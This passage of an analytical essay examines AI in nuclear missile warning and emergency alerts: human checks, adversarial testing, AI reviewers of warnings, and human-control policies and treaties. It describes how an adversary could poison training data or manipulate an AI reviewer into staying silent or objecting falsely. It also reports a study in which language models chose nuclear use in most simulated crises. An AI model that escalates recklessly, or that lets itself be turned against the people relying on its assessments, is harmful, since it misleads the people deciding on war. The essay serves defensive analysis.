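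A strict provenance rule could also suppress good reports. A radar operator who notices something odd may have little documentation, while an adversary who plants five web pages gives a chatbot plenty to cite. Weak provenance is a reason to lower confidence in a report, but removing the report from view would give an attacker another way to hide an event.

### Why two people reading one summary are one check

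Organisations often respond to a mistake by requiring a second person's approval, as Hawaii did after its false missile alert. The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons so that no one can act alone with a weapon or its controls. Requiring two people protects against one who is confused or malicious, but it does not establish whether the information they both received is true.

Suppose that a share *c* of false AI summaries contain nothing that would reveal the error to a reader, and that each approver independently misses 10 percent of the errors in the rest. Then:

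chance that both people approve a false summary = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1²

If every error is visible, the chance that two approvers both pass a false summary is 1 percent. If half the false summaries look flawless, the chance is 50.5 percent, and a third approver would lower it only to 50.05 percent. These numbers are invented, but an adversary would try to bring the share of false summaries that look flawless as close to 100 percent as possible.

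The assumption that people check independently may also be too generous. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated cockpit. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced wrong actions but not missed events. Both crew members had access to the evidence that would have exposed the errors, but adding a second person did not ensure that anyone looked at it.

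Two people provide separate checks if they start from different evidence. One could read the AI assessment while the other examines sensor data and records a judgement before seeing the AI's conclusion. Agreement would then be evidence that the assessment is correct, provided the attacker had not also altered the sensor data, and disagreement would be a reason to investigate.

This arrangement takes longer, and requiring both people to approve would let an attacker block a real alert by misleading one of them. A compromise lets either person start reversible precautions but requires both to approve irreversible action. It does not solve the problem for public alerts, which are hard to withdraw but may have to go out within seconds.

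### What a human check needs

To stop a false alarm, a person needs enough time, evidence independent of the machine, and the authority to stop the action. Leaders' promises of human control usually concern the authority. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a neural network, a type of AI model whose reasoning is difficult to reconstruct.

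Earlier accidents show that having one or two of these is not enough. The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had authority over the missile, but only about a minute to decide and little outside information. The grid operators in Ohio had time and authority, but they trusted frozen alarms and dismissed callers who had better information. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had sensor data that contradicted their display, but their procedures required them to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship apparently had all three, though only just in time.

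An attacker can try to remove any of these safeguards. A launch from close range leaves less time, a compromised data link removes the independent evidence, and an attack during a shift change may come when the person with authority is out of the room. An urgent tone alone may persuade people that they have less time than they do.

An organisation can test whether its human check is realistic by timing, in an exercise, how long staff take after an alarm to find separate evidence, understand it and reach a person able to stop the action. If this takes four minutes, the check cannot protect a president who has the two or three minutes that Lewis estimated. Someone would still formally make the decision, but would have to rely on the machine's output.

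### Testing and practising against an adversary

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common way to assess AI for US nuclear command. Its tests would have operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure, then simulate attacks to see how both respond. Testing them together matters because some attacks cause harm through their effect on the operators. In the engine-maintenance experiment, for example, an attacker who could not produce a wrong decision could still send almost every case to a person for review.

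Such tests can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain, because an adversary needs only one kind of input the testers did not consider. Testers should therefore know how the defences work and keep adapting their attacks, as a well-informed adversary would.

Secrecy makes nuclear systems harder to test independently. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that nobody might notice poisoned training data until a crisis. Keeping test results secret is still reasonable, since a list of launches the system missed would help an attacker. A separate government team with access to the model could test it without publishing that list.

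Drills, like ordinary software tests, can fail to cover deliberate faults. A drill that measures only how quickly staff respond to an alarm rewards them for trusting the alarm. Staff also need to practise with a convincing false alarm, a real event that the AI has missed, and a display that keeps showing normal readings after its data have stopped. The last two are harder to run because the exercise has to begin without an alarm, and staff should not know when to start looking.

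Frequent drills can cause confusion if a real attack occurs during one. When air traffic controllers in Boston called the US military about a hijacking on 11 September 2001, an officer asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" A large exercise was scheduled. NORAD's commander told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, that switching to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff were on duty.

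Thirty seconds made little difference that morning, but Lewis says a president would have only two to three minutes. Exercise staff can prepare an authenticated message that ends a drill immediately.

### The dispute over AI in warning

A leader who keeps control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons could still base it on a manipulated AI assessment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers worry too much about machines making that decision. It describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but contends that no leader would hand over such an important choice. The article also treats deception and miscalculation as serious risks.

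Supporters expect AI to filter out more false alarms, notice faulty sensors and give leaders more time. Messmer thinks AI could find patterns faster and analyse warning data more thoroughly than people, giving leaders longer to decide and calm a crisis. Higgins expects similar benefits for the United States, which may have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate after detecting a launch. At the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France have also defended the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command.

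Critics point to the shortage of data on real attacks, the possibility of manipulation and the pressure to act faster. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that AI will probably increase the risk of miscalculation by weakening human control. He accepts that AI can process more information faster, but fears that the speed will leave people less room to oversee decisions and the plans behind them.

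These positions are closer than they first appear. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately but warned that it could shorten the time for deliberation. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) notes that many risks and benefits are interconnected because they come from the same features of the technology. Speed is one such feature.

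The data shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. US satellites regularly observe real launches, so developers have examples that can teach a model to tell a missile from solar glare. There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to recognise one has to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions about what an enemy would do. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises might misread the signals. The case for AI is therefore much stronger for filtering tracks than for judging an adversary's intentions.

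Manipulation weakens even the stronger case for AI, because an adversary could disguise a launch as the kind of noise a filter discards. Software that detects faulty sensors could help prevent another false alert like the one in Nevada, but an attacker might trick it into excluding a healthy sensor. Supporters can reply that human operators and older software can be deceived too. No public test compares them with AI under deliberate attack, so neither side can show which would do better.

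Whether AI would give leaders more time to decide is disputed, and the answer depends on who benefits from any minutes saved. If AI confirms a warning one minute sooner and nothing else changes, a president with two or three minutes to decide would have three or four. But military planners could use that minute to launch sooner, or rivals could field weapons that arrive faster. Because the technology alone does not determine the outcome, Higgins wants nuclear powers to treat AI as a way to gain time for decisions rather than to speed them up.

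According to AI Frontiers, boost-glide weapons, which separate from a rocket and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, could cut a decision window of roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket at launch, but ground radars would detect the low-flying glider later than a normal warhead. The main effect could therefore be to leave less time for a second, independent confirmation. Commanders under this pressure might be tempted to accept an AI assessment of the satellite data in place of that confirmation.

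It is unclear how far the US military has already integrated AI into its nuclear operations. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large amounts of data. AI Frontiers contends that militaries are not integrating AI into nuclear decisions. Both can be true if the command uses AI for analysis and people make the decisions. The commander's statement does not identify the systems involved, so it is weak evidence about missile warning.

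### Letting AI question a warning but not raise or confirm one

One compromise would let AI challenge a warning from other sensors but not start or confirm one. For example, it might flag that a supposed missile matches a falling rocket body, or that three of the stations reporting an earthquake share a failing data link. A manipulated model could not then create an attack warning by itself, and its access to more data might still help people reject false warnings.

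The difficulty is that an AI reviewer that can object to a warning also provides evidence when it does not. For any response from the reviewer:

new odds that the alarm is real = old odds × (chance of this response to a real alarm / chance of this response to a false one)

Suppose the reviewer objects to 80 percent of false alarms and 1 percent of real ones, and that its errors are independent of the sensors' errors. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, a joint alarm had a 91 percent chance of being real. That chance falls to 11 percent if the reviewer objects and rises to 98 percent if it does not. Officers would soon learn to treat the lack of an objection as confirmation, even if it did not count as confirmation under the rules.

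An adversary who manipulates the reviewer could keep it silent during a staged alarm, which would make the alarm more convincing, or make it object during a real attack, which could persuade officers that an alarm with a 91 percent chance of being real was probably false. The officers would not know that this manipulation had made the calculation invalid. The risk of suppressing a real warning is greatest if an objection automatically cancels the warning.

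Several restrictions would reduce the risk. To object to a warning, the AI would have to name a specific fault that a person could check in data that had not passed through the AI. A low probability of attack would not be enough. The original warning would stay on the screen during the check, and the objection would expire after a fixed time if nobody found support for it. The objection could not delay an order to take shelter or prepare aircraft. Operators could also monitor how often the AI objected, but this would not expose an attacker who saved the manipulation for one real launch.

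Under these rules an objection could still slow a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Whether that is acceptable depends on a country's forces. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for an answer, because it can still retaliate after the warheads land. The United States has such submarines, but it also keeps intercontinental missiles in silos at known locations, where an attack could destroy them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that Congress has now written a minimum of 400 deployed intercontinental missiles into permanent US law. People who consider it essential to launch those missiles before they are hit will object to any delay, while people who would rather not launch on a doubtful warning will welcome it.

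Earthquake warnings leave no time for such a review, so an AI reviewer could be more useful after an alert has gone out, helping staff find errors and issue a correction sooner.

### What the rules on human control cover

No public law or international agreement appears to forbid a nuclear-armed state from acting on an unverified warning. The US requirement for confirmation by two types of sensor comes closest, but it is a military practice whose details are mostly secret. Most other rules concern who makes the final decision.

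In Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year, Congress set out a policy on AI and nuclear deterrence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it requires that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section is a statement of policy, although AI Frontiers presents it as a law that keeps a human in the loop. Its wording protects the step after the president has decided. If a false AI assessment misled the president into giving an order, people could still carry out that order in full compliance with the policy.

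In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" would cover warnings. But this was administration policy, which a later president can change without Congress.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, includes no way to check compliance, and does not specify how much of a warning AI may produce. AI Frontiers suggests the leaders agreed easily because neither would have considered letting AI make that decision.

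The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The resolution recognises that malfunction or intrusion could lead to misleading outputs. It does not define oversight or require raw data, independent sensors or a minimum time for checking.

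The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, no nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia objected that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits. But Britain and France have a policy of keeping humans involved in actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, so their opposition does not necessarily mean they want less human control.

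| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US confirmation by two sensor types | Whether officers treat an attack warning as valid | Military practice, with few public details |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act | How people carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in an act of Congress |
| US-China statement of November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment without verification |
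| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Not legally binding and without a nuclear-armed supporter |

Diplomacy since then has produced little that binds the states with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to address AI. In June, UN members met in Geneva for an informal exchange, the first UN-organised meeting on military AI in general (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The General Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its session beginning in September 2026.

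On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons issued a declaration calling on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all nine of those states boycotted the conference. The declaration adds political pressure but does not bind them.

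None of these texts would have applied to the AI-written report about the Chinese ship, because no nuclear command system was involved. A false report can therefore start a conventional confrontation between nuclear powers without breaking the rules meant to keep AI under human control.

### Launch notices and hotlines

Older agreements deal with false warnings more directly. In a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The drafters were not thinking of machine learning, but the wording could cover a manipulated AI detector.

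A 1988 US-Soviet agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. Both agreements bind Russia as the Soviet Union's successor and have no fixed end date. They are separate from New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send notices under the 1988 agreement.

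Coverage elsewhere is uneven. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that includes notices of ballistic missile and space launches, but China has not. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but no publicly known one with the United States. It still gave the United States some advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, so notice is possible without a formal agreement.

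Advance notice of a launch gives officers something to compare with a sensor report, but only if it reaches them. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but the Russian radar crews never received it. An adversary could also announce a test to cover an attack, hoping that officers would dismiss the first signs of a real launch. In 1941, an officer in Hawaii dismissed a radar report of incoming Japanese planes because he was expecting friendly aircraft. Officers therefore still need sensor data to confirm that the number of missiles, their origin and their direction match the notice.

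Leaders can use a hotline to ask about a launch, but a denial is weak evidence because an attacker would probably deny it too. A call is more useful when a third party has staged the alarm. The accused country may have information that helps expose the deception, and it can learn that the other side's military precautions are a response to a false warning. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

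Sharing warning data would be a stronger safeguard than a denial. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange information about missile launches from their own warning systems. The centre never opened, but it would have given each side a source outside its own sensors and software, though not one it could fully trust.
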